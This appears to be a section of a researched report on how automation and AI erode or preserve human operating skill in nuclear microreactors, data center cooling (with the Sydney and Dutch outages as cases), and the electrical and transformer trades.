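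A 10 MW reactor might lose its heat through the walls of its vessel. If each square meter of hot steel gives off 5 kilowatts, shedding 0.1 MW takes 20 square meters, about the area of the side wall of a tank two meters wide and just over three meters tall. Shedding 30 MW would take 6,000 square meters, most of a soccer field.

Small reactors have this advantage because heat depends on volume, while cooling depends on surface area. If two reactors have the same shape and make the same heat per liter, the one with 300 times the power has 300 times the volume but only about 45 times the surface, so each square meter has to shed nearly seven times as much heat. Even in a small reactor, the chain reaction still has to stop, air has to reach the vessel, and the fuel has to survive the temperature it reaches.

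Developers also have a financial reason to do without operators. A reactor that produces 10 MW of heat generates about 3 MW of electricity, or about 24,000 megawatt-hours a year if it runs 90 percent of the time. Twenty operators at an assumed $200,000 a year each would add about $170 to the cost of every megawatt-hour. At a 1,000 MW plant, the same crew would add about 50 cents.

### What the newer rules allow

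The NRC's Part 53, which covers new reactors of any size, took effect on April 29, 2026, according to American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* (2026). The rule lets companies justify their crew sizes by analysis instead of following a fixed table. Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework* explains that plants whose safety doesn't rely on human action can use "generally licensed reactor operators" in place of individually licensed ones. According to the eCFR, these plants still need enough of these operators to monitor the reactor continually and provide "continuity of responsibility."

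A proposed rule for microreactors, Part 57, would go further. To qualify, a reactor would have to contain no more than 10 metric tons of nuclear fuel material, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*. It would also have to expose someone at the site boundary to no more than 1 rem of radiation in an accident, about what an average American receives in a year and a half.

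The NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) classifies a plant as "operator-dependent" if someone has to act to keep radiation below the limit, and "operator-independent" if nobody does. Operators at operator-dependent plants would still need individual NRC licenses.

| | Large reactors today | Operator-independent plants under Part 57 |
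|---|---|---|
| Crew size | Fixed minimum | A plan that the company proposes and the NRC approves |
| License | The NRC licenses each person | One general license covers everyone who qualifies |
| Simulator | Has to match the plant closely | The company can use a partial simulator or the reactor itself |
| Staying in practice | A set number of shifts every three months | The company's own program |
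| Medical exam | Every two years | None required |

Part 57 would also permit remote and autonomous operation. The NRC expects this to be "a paradigm shift" and asked the public whether to allow it and what extra requirements might be needed. At sites with no staff, companies using more highly enriched fuel would have to check their inventory at least every six months. According to POWER Magazine, a single licensed operator could oversee a whole fleet of reactors. Operators would still need to be able to shut a reactor down immediately by hand.

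In load following, a plant automatically changes its output in response to an outside signal. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) notes that the older rules don't allow this but Part 53 does, with safeguards. Part 57 would allow it too. Since AI data centers' power demand can swing quickly, the signal might come from a data center's own software, and nobody at the reactor would have to approve each change. A fixed control program might be able to run an autonomous reactor without AI, and engineers could inspect and repair it more easily than an AI system.

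A presidential order set a deadline of November 23, 2026, for a final version of Part 57. Part 57 was still a proposal in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major reactor change completed under that order.

### What developers have asked for

*NRC proposed rule aims for speedier microreactor licensing* (Acharya, 2026) lists data centers first among the uses the rule is meant to serve. But most early applications from developers courting technology companies were for permission to build. Kairos Power, which has an agreement with Google, received construction permits for a test reactor in 2023 and a two-reactor plant in 2024. X-energy, which Amazon backs, and the chemical company Dow applied in 2025 to build four reactors in Texas. Companies don't have to settle their crew sizes until they apply for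 a license to operate.

Oklo, which has a preliminary agreement with the data center company Switch, applied in 2020 to build and run a 1.5 MW reactor. The NRC rejected the application in 2022 because Oklo hadn't supplied enough safety information.

NuScale, which also hopes to supply data centers, made more progress on staffing. In 2021, the NRC accepted its plan for three licensed operators to run up to 12 small reactors from one control room. The old rule requires five people for two reactors. The plan still keeps licensed operators in the control room at all times.

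Companies that apply under the older rules must request an exemption to use smaller crews. NRC guidance for judging these requests says advanced automation will likely change the size and duties of crews.

### Rebuilding the crew of a closed plant

Technology companies are also paying to reopen large reactors. In September 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy power from Three Mile Island's undamaged reactor, which had closed in 2019. Its owner, Constellation, renamed it the Crane Clean Energy Center. Google made a similar agreement in October 2025 for Duane Arnold, an Iowa plant that closed in 2020.

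An operator's license expires when the operator leaves the company or no longer needs it for the job, so a closed plant soon has no one licensed to run it. To restart it, the owner has to find former operators or train new ones, and get the plant's simulator working before they can practice. Training takes up to two years, so the first classes need to start long before the reactor does. Constellation said in June 2025 that it had filled nearly 400 jobs, about two-thirds of the planned workforce, at Crane, which it aimed to restart in 2027.

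Palisades in Michigan, which closed in 2022, was further along, though its main customers are rural electric cooperatives. Its owner, Holtec, brought back former employees and trained operators on the plant's simulator. In August 2025, the NRC let the plant return to operating status, and licensed operators went back on shift.

These cases suggest that a company can rebuild a crew a few years after a plant closes. But the owners had advantages that wouldn't last through a longer gap. Many former employees were still of working age, and the companies running more than 90 other American reactors had kept training operators and instructors. If every plant had run without licensed operators for 30 years, an owner would find few experienced operators to hire and nobody to train new ones.

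### Why the law requires a person

A regulator might require an operator for safety, for accountability or to preserve the skill. The rules for large reactors serve all three purposes, because the person responsible for the reactor also has to practice controlling it. Autonomous reactors make it possible to separate these purposes.

Under Part 57, whether an operator needs an individual license depends on the reactor's safety. If the reactor stays within the radiation limit without an operator's help, the NRC sees less reason to do its own testing of each operator. This makes sense as radiation protection, because people living near a reactor that cools itself gain little from an operator's ability to manage a coolant leak that can't cause a serious release.

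The operator's remaining role is mostly about accountability. Someone has to hold a license to work the controls, and someone has to be responsible for the plant. In an emergency, a generally licensed operator could also authorize the company to break the conditions of its license to protect the public. The NRC doesn't expect these operators to be needed for safety, but it wants someone to have this authority in an unforeseen situation. To use it well, an operator would need to understand the reactor deeply, probably more deeply than to follow a written procedure.

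Preserving the skill is not the main purpose of any of these rules. Part 57 would require continuing training and exams, but only in the duties that operators still have. If the company automated a task, its operators might no longer have to practice it. The NRC recognizes that "very long periods may elapse" before someone at one of these plants has to control the reaction by hand. The general license would remain valid during that time as long as the job might someday require manual control, though the company would need a program to keep its operators proficient.

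The radiation limit also doesn't measure whether a plant can keep producing electricity. Suppose an autonomous controller fails and the reactor shuts down and cools itself. The public is safe, but the data center has lost power, and people have to find the fault and restart the reactor. If nobody knew how to do that without the controller, the plant would pass the NRC's safety test but people couldn't maintain it.

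### Whether watching is enough

Operators at large reactors already spend most of their time watching. They can work the required shifts for a year without starting up a reactor, and uneventful hours still count. If they stay competent, simulator training is probably a large part of the reason. Bainbridge's argument about operators who only monitor suggests that watching alone wouldn't keep them competent. The NRC seems to have had the same concern when it wrote its older rules, which require regular tests as well as regular shifts.

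This evidence is only indirect, because a reactor operator who just watches for years would lose her license under those rules. Reactor operators would probably forget more slowly than the students who learned to start up a simulated waste-water plant, but after a few years without practice they might still be unable to restart a reactor without help.

Remote operation might give each person more practice. Suppose a reactor needs someone to take control once every ten years on average. If five people took turns overseeing one reactor, each would take control about once in 50 years. If the same five oversaw 20 reactors, each would do so every two and a half years. But a software fault or cyberattack could hit all 20 reactors at once, and the one operator on duty would have to deal with them in turn.

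It would also leave far fewer people with the skill. The NRC's cost analysis for Part 57 assumes 2,235 applicants over 40 years. If each built one reactor and staffed it like a large reactor, they would need about 45,000 operators. If one person could oversee 20 reactors, they would need about 560 operators.

A data center company could protect itself by requiring in its power contract that the reactor's operators practice manual control. For example, they could have to restart the reactor by hand after each planned shutdown, with the automatic safety systems still on but the autonomous controller off. The reactor would already be out of service, so the exercise might add only a few hours of lost output.

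## AI control of data center cooling and operations

Google has used AI to help cool its data centers since 2016. Software with fixed rules already handled most of the minute-by-minute control, so operators have lost less practice to the AI than it might seem. But people are still the last resort when cooling stops, and in a hall full of AI servers they may have only a few minutes to act.

### The cooling loop

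In a typical chilled-water system, fans blow hot air from the servers across coils filled with cold water. Pumps send the warmed water to a chiller, a refrigeration machine that moves the heat into a second loop of water. That water flows to cooling towers outside, where some of it evaporates and takes the heat with it. On cold days, the system can often cool the water without running the chiller's compressor.

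The main controller chooses setpoints, which are target values such as a water temperature. Simpler controllers then adjust the valves and motors to reach them.

| Setting | Tradeoff |
|---|---|
| Temperature of the chilled water | Colder water cools the servers better but makes the chillers work harder |
| Temperature of the water returning from the towers | Colder water takes more fan power but lets the chillers use less |
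| Number of chillers running | One is more efficient when there is little heat to remove, and two when there is a lot |
| Pump speed | Faster flow carries more heat but uses more power |

The best value for each setting in a cooling system depends on the other settings, the weather and the servers' workload. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a system with 12 settings. If each had only five possible values, there would be about 244 million combinations (5¹²). Engineers therefore usually write a set of rules, called the sequence of operations, that works acceptably in most conditions but is rarely the most efficient choice.

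### From advice to direct control

Google's first system only recommended settings, which operators reviewed and applied. *DeepMind AI reduces energy used for cooling Google data centers by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks trained on records from thousands of sensors. Some predicted how much energy the building would use, while others predicted its temperature and pressure over the next hour, to rule out settings that would break a limit.

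The system cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40 percent and cut the overhead, all the energy that doesn't go to the servers, by 15 percent. Data Centre Magazine (2026) reported the second figure as a 15 percent improvement in power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total energy divided by the servers' energy, but that can't be right for an efficient site. If a building used 112 MW to run 100 MW of servers, a 15 percent cut in the total would leave less power than the servers needed. Cutting the 12 MW of overhead by 15 percent would save 1.8 MW.

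Operators learned from the AI's recommendations, for example, that spreading the cooling over more machines could save energy. But following the recommendations took too much effort, so they asked whether Google could get similar savings without it. In 2018, Google let the AI control the cooling directly. Every five minutes, it read the sensors, predicted the effects of different actions and sent the selected actions to the data center, as Gamble and Gao explain in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018). At launch, cooling was 12 percent more efficient than before AI control, and nine months later it was about 30 percent more efficient. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier 40 percent, partly because Google kept the new system within narrower limits for safety.

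The AI discarded any action it rated as low-confidence, then checked the rest against limits set by the operators. The data center's own control system checked the chosen action again before carrying it out. Operators could leave AI mode at any time, and control would pass smoothly to the site's existing rules. This is a good way to stop using the AI, but other software takes over, so it doesn't test whether people could run the cooling by hand.

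Another approach, model-predictive control, needed very little training. It uses a model of how the equipment responds to plan several steps ahead, carries out the first step, then plans again. Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues (2018) report in *Data Center Cooling Using Model-Predictive Control* that their system learned to control temperature and airflow on a server floor safely after a few hours of exploration. They also found it more efficient than the existing controllers, which only corrected each reading that strayed from its target. If a company stopped trusting a controller like this, it could replace it fairly quickly, provided its sensors still worked.

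Luo and colleagues, of DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane, tested AI control outside data centers, at a university's chiller plant and in a building with shops, apartments and a clinic. Every five minutes, the AI evaluated about 100,000 combinations of settings, discarded those it predicted would break a limit and usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use. For three months at each site, the AI and the ordinary rules controlled the plant on alternate days. In similar weather and with similar amounts of heat to remove, the AI used 9 percent less energy at the university and 13 percent less in the other building. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes these as two field experiments, not a broad rollout.

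The experiments also showed that the AI depended on people who knew the plant. It had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the resulting conditions. Facility managers could easily tell whether a situation was acceptable, but they struggled to write down every limit in advance. Sometimes their limits conflicted and left the AI with no permitted action, so engineers had to ask which ones really mattered. A later generation that had only watched the AI might not know which limits to set.

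Sensor readings drift over the years, and Luo and colleagues found that the AI learned to allow for some of this error. That makes the AI more reliable, but a technician who switches it off and takes over must work from the inaccurate readings and may not know that they are wrong.

### AI and robots at work today

In January 2026, Data Centre Magazine called Google's system the industry's most visible use of machine learning in data center operations. Most other operators are more cautious. The Uptime Institute, a company that surveys and certifies data centers, found in its *Global Data Center Survey 2025* (2025) that most would let AI analyze sensor data and predict maintenance needs, but not control equipment. According to Techstrong IT's *Survey enterprise IT shifts off premises as AI reshapes data centers* (2026), operators still trusted AI control much less this year, and 52 percent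 thought AI made facilities more efficient, down from 58 percent in 2025. So fixed rules probably still control the cooling at most sites.

Robots have so far done narrow jobs in data centers. Naver, a South Korean internet company, uses them to move and store servers at its data center in Sejong. In 2024, Microsoft researchers described robots for handling optical transceivers, the small plug-in parts that connect servers to fiber cables. Server halls suit robots because they have flat floors and rows of identical racks. If monitoring software has identified the faulty part, the robot only has to swap it. Liquid cooling makes swapping parts harder because the robot may also have to disconnect a hose without spilling coolant.

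People could relearn how to swap a server tray fairly quickly. Repairing a chiller is much harder to relearn, and a robot built for server racks can't do it. If robots take over the racks, the remaining technicians might spend more of their time on pumps and chillers. But a company could also cut the night shift, which would leave fewer people to restart the cooling in an emergency.

### The time people have after cooling fails

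Suppose a hall contains 1 MW of servers and 1,000 cubic meters of air, and the cooling stops while the servers keep running. The air weighs about 1,200 kilograms, and warming each kilogram by 1°C takes about 1 kilojoule. Warming all of it by 1°C therefore takes about 1.2 megajoules, and the servers give off 1 megajoule every second. If nothing else absorbed the heat, the air would warm by about 0.8°C per second, or 20°C in 24 seconds.

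The equipment absorbs heat too. In general:

time = *C* × Δ*T* / *P*

Here *C* is the energy needed to warm everything by 1°C, Δ*T* is the temperature rise the servers can tolerate, and *P* is the rate at which they give off heat. The table assumes that each rack weighs one metric ton and takes 0.5 MJ to warm by 1°C.

| What absorbs the heat from 1 MW of servers | Time to warm by 20°C |
|---|---|
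| Air alone | 24 seconds |
| Air and 100 racks that draw 10 kilowatts each | 17 minutes |
| Air and 10 racks that draw 100 kilowatts each | 2 minutes |

The real times could be longer, because walls and floors absorb some heat, or shorter, because metal warms more slowly than air and the air could become too hot before the racks had absorbed their share. Still, packing the same power into fewer racks leaves people much less time. Techstrong IT reports that nearly a quarter of operators now have at least some racks above 30 kilowatts, and a smaller but growing number have racks above 100.

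Many sites keep a tank of chilled water for emergencies. If 50 cubic meters of water can warm by 10°C before it is too warm to use, it absorbs about 2,100 MJ, enough to cool 1 MW of servers for 35 minutes. The pumps and fans have to keep running to carry heat from the servers to the water. The time available can also vary within one site. *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling*, by the engineering firm Cundall, describes a simulation that the firm compared with a live test in October 2025. Chillers closest to the servers received warmer water sooner than those farther away.

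With liquid cooling, the time before chips overheat can shrink to seconds. Coolant flows through a metal plate on each chip and carries heat away far better than air, but if it stops, little besides the plate can absorb the chip's heat. A chip that draws 1 kilowatt would warm a one-kilogram copper plate by about 2.6°C per second, or 20°C in eight seconds. Battery power for the pumps can prevent this, and the chips can slow down or shut off automatically.

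Technicians can't react that fast, and an AI that changes its settings every five minutes is too slow even for the two-minute case in the table. Simple on-site controls have to provide the fast protection, leaving people to work out why the cooling stopped and restart it.

### Too few people on the roof in Sydney

On August 30, 2023, lightning struck electrical equipment 18 miles from a Microsoft data center campus in Sydney. The voltage dipped and tripped the chillers. Some restarted automatically, but 13 didn't, so technicians had to go up to the roofs and restart them one at a time.

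By the time the team reached the last five chillers, the water in their loop was too hot and a safety mechanism kept the chillers from restarting, according to Microsoft's review, quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *Staffing levels are data centers at risk of unnecessary outages*. Those five cooled two data halls, which needed at least four working chillers. Some equipment began to shut down automatically, and nearly three hours after the dip, staff started shutting down the rest remotely. That let the water cool enough to restart the chillers. The halls returned to a safe temperature almost five hours after the dip, but a few cloud services took days to recover fully.

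Microsoft at first blamed staffing, calling the night team "insufficient to restart the chillers in a timely manner" in a preliminary review quoted in iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus*. The company temporarily increased the team from three technicians to seven. It later explained that other staff had been on site and that the three were only the people available to reset chillers. It also concluded that three would have been enough if they had started with the chillers serving the most heavily loaded halls.

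If the team needed ten minutes for each chiller, including the walk, it would have started on the last five after 80 minutes. If it had started with those five, it would have finished them in 50 minutes, while the water was probably still cool enough. So the team needed to know which halls were heating up fastest, as well as how to restart a chiller. An AI assistant could have worked out the restart order in seconds, but a printed list could also have provided it.

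Microsoft then updated its software so that the chillers would restart automatically. Michael Hughes, who ran its data centers in the region, argued that people should never have had to intervene. He is probably right, since software can restart 13 chillers at once. But technicians will now get less practice at restarting chillers manually, which they will need to do when the software fails.

### A switch set to manual in the Netherlands

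A small electrical fault also stopped the cooling at a Dutch data center that Google uses but another company operates. According to Google Cloud's *Incident Report* (2026), the voltage dropped for three milliseconds at 1:24 a.m. local time on July 16, 2026. The chillers still had power, but their controller went offline and didn't signal the water pumps to restart. Without flowing water, the chillers shut down. Construction work had put the backup cooling system out of service.

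| Time after the voltage drop | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 minutes | Google's engineers receive an alert about the loss of power |
| 15 minutes | The first customers have service disruptions |
| 41 minutes | Network switches pass 60°C |
| 1 hour 20 minutes | Google's engineers receive an alert about rising temperatures in the hall |
| 2 hours 5 minutes | The hall reaches 44°C, above the safe limit for its machines |
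| 3 hours 31 minutes | Staff have shut down all the machines they can reach remotely |
| 4 hours 41 minutes | The cooling has fully recovered |

Staff restored the cooling by switching the pumps from automatic to manual. Google Cloud doesn't report how long they took to find the cause, but the first customers had lost service long before the pumps ran again. The hall warmed far more slowly than the dense AI racks in the example would, so the same delay could have done much more harm in a hall built for AI.

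A battery would probably have been the cheapest protection. The facility's staff have since given the chiller controllers a temporary backup power supply, which might have prevented the whole cooling failure. Nobody had expected this fault, but the manual switch still worked because it bypassed the controller. A company that removed such switches because its controller was so reliable would save very little and lose its simplest way to recover.

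Google plans to investigate the pump controls, set earlier temperature alerts and improve automatic shutdown. The team behind one of the storage services also plans monthly emergency drills with the data center's staff. None of these measures depends on AI, and the quoted parts of Google's report and Microsoft's review don't attribute the failure to an AI system. Both documents are evidence about automation in general, but an AI controller that needed the same pumps and sensors could fail for the same reasons.

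### Fewer mistakes and less practice

AI could prevent many failures that people cause. Over three years, nearly 40 percent of organizations had a major outage because of human error, according to Uptime figures in McMorrow Reports' *Uptime's 7th annual data center outage analysis shows improvement but new risks*. In 85 percent of these outages, staff hadn't followed a procedure or the procedure was flawed. Uptime Institute (2026) found that failure to follow procedures was still the leading cause of such outages, but warned that more automation can cause different problems.

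An outage in November 2025 is an example of a preventable mistake. Markets run by CME Group, a large financial exchange company, stopped for more than ten hours after a data center near Chicago overheated. CyrusOne, which owns the data center, blamed staff and contractors for not following its procedure for draining cooling towers before freezing weather (*CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says*, Bloomberg, 2025). *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (Bloomberg, 2025) describes a confidential CyrusOne analysis showing that the technical problems began about 12 hours before the outage.

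An AI system that monitored the forecast could have reminded the staff to drain the towers, then checked the sensors to confirm they had. The staff would still do the job themselves, so they wouldn't lose any skill. Using AI to check people's work seems the safest place to start, especially at sites where procedures cause more trouble than inefficient setpoints.

Operators have become less hopeful about such benefits. In *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (2026), the Uptime Institute reports that 40 percent of operators see fewer human errors as a potential benefit of AI, down 11 percentage points from 2025. It also sees valid concerns about AI's effect on staff performance, although AI could simplify some jobs and help companies fill vacancies sooner. Newcomers in these simpler jobs would probably learn less about the plant.

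Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis 2026* (2026) finds that outages per site have probably fallen for five years in a row, though the improvement has slowed. Fewer outages also give technicians less practice with real emergencies.

A company could reasonably accept some loss of skill in return for fewer mistakes. Suppose that over 20 years, human error causes five three-hour outages at a site, and a failed control system causes a sixth, which practiced staff also fix in three hours. The total is 18 hours. If AI prevents four of the five human errors, but staff who are out of practice need ten hours to recover from the failed control system, the total falls to 13 hours.

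That calculation treats each site separately. As with a fleet of remotely run reactors, one software fault could disable many sites at once, but experienced staff could help at only a few of them. The calculation also assumes that the company wants the AI back. If the company didn't, the mistakes the AI used to prevent would matter less than whether anyone could still operate the plant.

Staffing matters at least as much as skill. John Booth, a data center consultant quoted by Data Center Dynamics, says a night shift usually has three people and outside contractors often promise to respond within four hours. In Sydney and the Netherlands, customers lost service in well under four hours. AI gives owners a reason to make the night shift even smaller, because it leaves staff with less to do on nearly every night.

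Regular practice at running the cooling without AI would cost little. The field trials by Luo and colleagues show that a plant can switch between AI and ordinary rules every day. Suppose a large site's cooling uses 10 MW under the rules and 9 MW under AI. Running on the rules for one day a month would use an extra 24 megawatt-hours, which costs about $1,900 at $80 per megawatt-hour. It would also show whether the rules still suit the equipment. Dan Fuenffinger, a Google data center operator, praised the AI by saying that "rules don't get better over time." The rules will become a worse fallback if engineers add chillers and servers for years without updating them.

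Running on the rules for a day tests the software but gives people little practice. To practice, technicians could stop a spare chiller once a month, restart it by hand and run its pumps with the controller off, while the other chillers cooled the servers. The company could time the restart, multiply by the number of chillers on site to estimate how long restarting them all would take, and compare that with how long the stored chilled water would last. If the restarts would take longer, the company would need more people on the night shift or a bigger tank.

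## Electricians, line workers and transformer builders

The AI boom has raised demand for electricians, for the line workers who connect new sites to the grid, and for the factory workers who build transformers. AI companies can't find enough electricians to wire their data centers, though they can automate much of the cooling. More people are learning these trades, and they use their skills every day. How long this lasts depends on how much of the work machines can take over and on what happens when the building boom ends.

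### Work that varies from site to site

An electrician reads the diagrams, bends metal conduit to fit around whatever is in the way, pulls cables through it and connects them. Small mistakes matter at the currents a data center uses. If a loose bolt adds 50 millionths of an ohm of resistance to a joint carrying 2,000 amps, the joint gives off an extra 200 watts of heat (2,000² × 0.00005), which can eventually burn the insulation around it.

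Electricians also find and repair faults. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Electricians*, wiring a new building is often less complicated than maintaining an existing one, where workers have to identify the problem and may struggle to reach the broken part. The boom is mostly in new buildings, so apprentices get more practice at installation than at finding faults.

Line workers put up poles and towers, string cables between them and repair them after storms. They often work on live lines so that customers keep their power. A worker in an insulated bucket may have to move a live wire off a cracked insulator and onto a temporary support without letting it touch anything else. Robots do best at jobs that are the same every time, and storm damage usually differs from pole to pole.

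### Winding a transformer by hand

A transformer has two sets of coils around a steel core. Current in one coil magnetizes the core, which induces a current in the other, according to AVEVA's *How to build a power transformer*. The number of turns in each coil sets the voltage. To step 138,000 volts down to 13,800, the first coil needs ten times as many turns as the second.

Prolec GE Waukesha's *Reliable Manufacturing Process* (2024) sets out how one American manufacturer builds them:

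1. Workers cut thin sheets of steel and stack them into a core.
2. Winders wrap insulated conductor around a cylinder to make each coil.
3. A crew lowers the coils onto the core and closes it with a steel beam across the top.
4. Workers wire the coils together and dry the whole assembly, because moisture weakens the insulation.
5. They put it in a tank, add radiators and controls, and test it.

High-voltage coils are the hardest to wind. Virginia Transformer, another American manufacturer, describes a coil made of many flat discs, all wound from one continuous length of copper. The first disc runs from the inside out, so the second has to run from the outside in. The winder winds the second disc from the inside out too, then turns the whole section over by hand. The company says this takes extremely skilled and experienced winders.

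Virginia Transformer has invested in automatic winding machines to eliminate human errors. O*NET OnLine's *Coil Winders, Tapers, and Finishers*, a US government job description, lists both "hand winder" and "auto-winder" as job titles. Winding is probably the easiest part of the trade to automate. Lowering the coils onto the core and connecting them is harder to automate because utilities often order large transformers a few at a time, each to its own design.

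Buyers wait years for transformers. In mid-2025, American lead times averaged 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the units that connect power plants to the grid, according to Wood Mackenzie figures in POWER Magazine. Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) puts the average for switchgear, the cabinets of circuit breakers and switches that electricians install on site, at 44 weeks. ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (May 2026) cited an estimate from PwC analysts of up to four years for high-capacity transformers. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* puts the wait at more than a year for most power transformers and more than two years for the largest.

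A shortage of winders is only one cause of transformer delays. Megaproject reports that specialized factory equipment can take two to four years to buy and that the steel for cores is scarce. *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion* (Patel, 2026) describes two-year waits for bushings, the insulated fittings that carry wires through the tank wall. Even a factory with plenty of winders could finish its coils and then have to wait for a part.

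Transformer manufacturers are expanding production. *Hitachi to double US production of small and medium-sized power transformers* (Walton, 2026) reports that Hitachi will build units of up to 160 megavolt-amperes in Mississippi, large enough to supply a 100 MW data center. According to Power Peak Digest, Rystad finds that lead times and prices have largely stopped rising, and new plants could shorten the longest waits between 2026 and 2028. Each new plant also has to train people to build transformers, so this is one of the few parts of AI infrastructure where the number of people with a rare skill is clearly growing.

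### Why supply is slow

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes figures for the two larger trades. The line worker figures come from its *Electrical Power-Line Installers and Repairers*, except the pay figure, which is more recent.

| | Electricians | Line workers |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs in the United States | 821,000 (2025) | 127,400 (2024) |
| Median pay, May 2025 | $63,190 | $95,320 |
| Time to qualify | Four or five years | Three or four years |
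| Expected growth over ten years | 9% | 7% |
| Expected openings per year | 72,700 | 10,700 |

About nine in ten openings for electricians come from people leaving the occupation, because the number of jobs grows by only about 7,600 a year. A trade therefore needs a steady flow of apprentices even when it isn't growing.

Suppose a trade has 10,000 qualified workers and loses 3 percent of them each year. It needs 300 new workers a year to stay the same size. If apprenticeships last five years and nobody drops out, 1,500 people have to be in training at any time, or about one for every seven qualified workers.

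If the trade must also grow by 10 percent a year, it needs 1,300 new workers in the first year, and they had to start training five years earlier, when few employers expected the boom. In the fifth year it needs about 1,900. To meet demand in all five years, employers would have needed nearly 8,000 apprentices in training at the start, or four for every five qualified workers. Few crews could teach that many beginners and still finish their own work.

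Electrician jobs may be harder to fill in practice. The official figures imply that nearly 8 percent of electricians leave the occupation each year, although people with earlier experience can fill some of the openings. Fortune (2026) reports a concern that AI-related buildings are more complex, which makes experienced instructors more valuable just as many older workers near retirement.

### Vacancies and training budgets

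In December, Hale (2026) reported in *US data center firms are struggling to fill technician vacancies* on a study of the people who look after data centers once they open. The study found that half of the technician jobs stayed advertised for more than a month. That alone doesn't prove a shortage, because American employers take an average of 56 days to hire a skilled tradesperson and 54 to hire a tech worker, according to the staffing company Randstad, cited by Construction Dive.

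*Almost a quarter of data center staff could retire* (Cawley, 2026) covers possible retirements over the next decade. That is about the normal rate for a workforce with evenly spread ages, but it is still high for an industry that has grown so quickly and ought to have many young workers.

NC Chamber's *The data center job boom is real* (2026), citing the job site Indeed, reports that six in every 1,000 American job postings are now related to data centers, up from two in May 2023. Half of these postings are for IT support and operations or installation and maintenance, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026).

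In the Associated General Contractors of America's *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis* (2026), 81 percent of construction firms with openings for electricians said the jobs were hard to fill, the highest share for any craft. Worker shortages had delayed projects at 42 percent of all firms, and late electrical equipment at 29 percent. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, calls the shortage of electrical workers the biggest problem slowing the company's American data centers, according to Fortune (2026). Some of Microsoft's electricians commute 75 miles.

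AI companies have begun to pay for training. Fierce Network, citing The New York Times, reports that Meta, Google and the investment company BlackRock have together pledged more than $265 million to train electricians, carpenters and other tradespeople. That is about $3,600 for each electrician's job that opens in a year, much less than a five-year apprenticeship costs. It is also tiny next to the $6.7 trillion that McKinsey expects the world to invest in data centers through 2030, as cited in *Google data center lead says ‘hundreds of thousands’ of skilled trade jobs* (Fore, 2026).

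In 2025, Google agreed to support a program run by the electricians' union and contractors to train 30,000 new apprentices by 2030. Even if all of them qualified, they would fill less than half of one year's openings. Meta offers a free four-week fiber technician course. A course that short can prepare someone for a particular job on a construction site, but it can't produce an electrician who can diagnose an unfamiliar fault.

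### What scarcity has won for workers

A month of delay costs a data center's owner far more than a month of electricians' wages. Suppose a site will earn $80 million a month once it opens, and the 500 electricians wiring it cost $8 million a month. Doubling their pay for ten months would cost the owner an extra $80 million, the same as the revenue lost to a one-month delay.

Individual workers do benefit. Fifty-five percent of firms in the contractors' survey had raised hourly workers' base pay by more than they did the year before. Among firms that reported on the effects of data center projects, 30 percent said turnover had increased, probably because workers were leaving for better offers. In *‘It’s about taking care of people’*, Obando (2026) describes contractors adding benefits on and off the job site to attract crews.

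But national pay figures don't yet suggest that electricians have much bargaining power. Their median pay rose only 1.3 percent between May 2024 and May 2025, compared with 3 percent for line workers and for all workers. An influx of lower-paid beginners could have held the median down, and the figures predate much of the 2026 boom. Data center jobs also pay more than similar work elsewhere, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. Manufacturers have benefited from the transformer shortage. Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* found that their profit margins on power transformers had quadrupled.

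Higher pay can't quickly increase the number of electricians. Macrina Wilkins of the contractors' association argues in *The profession AI is hitting the hardest* (Green, 2026) that higher wages mostly move the same people between employers, and that a contractor without enough skilled workers is "just going to have to wait." So the shortage already slows AI expansion, even though no one organized it.

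There are few well-known cases of crews using the labor shortage to win concessions or slow AI by refusing or stopping data center work. Some disputes may have gone unnoticed, because the US government's regular list of major strikes leaves out those with fewer than 1,000 workers. American building unions have generally supported data centers, which give their members work. They often negotiate project labor agreements, which set pay and hiring rules for a whole site. Workers under these agreements have used their scarcity to get better terms, but they usually give up the right to strike until the project is finished.

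The clearest case in AI infrastructure is TSMC's first Arizona fab. In 2023, TSMC blamed a shortage of skilled workers for a delay to the plant and sought visas for hundreds of workers from Taiwan. Local construction unions campaigned against the visas. That December, the two sides reached an agreement on training, safety and local hiring that still let TSMC bring in foreign specialists. The unions won better terms for their members without trying to stop the fab. Their members build fabs, whereas the members of the Samsung union that threatened to strike were already running the company's factories.

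Electricians who wire a data center also lose their bargaining power over it once it opens, though they can still refuse to work on the next one. Cleared4Takeoff's *Data Centers and Workforce Readiness* cites an estimate by Lightcast, a company that analyzes job markets, that a finished data center needs only 50 to 400 permanent staff.

### Prefabrication and robots

Contractors can use fewer electricians by building whole electrical rooms in factories and trucking them to the site. Suppose wiring a data center takes a million hours of work. If a factory does half of that work in 30 percent fewer hours, the total falls to 850,000 hours, with 500,000 of them on site. The factory can be in a region with more workers, or abroad.

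Workers who prefabricate electrical rooms in a factory may wire the same cabinet hundreds of times. They become very good at it but learn less about the rest of the building than an apprentice on site would. The repetition also makes their work easier for robots to take over. Electricians still have to connect the finished rooms to one another and test them, so prefabrication reduces the need for fully trained people but doesn't eliminate it.

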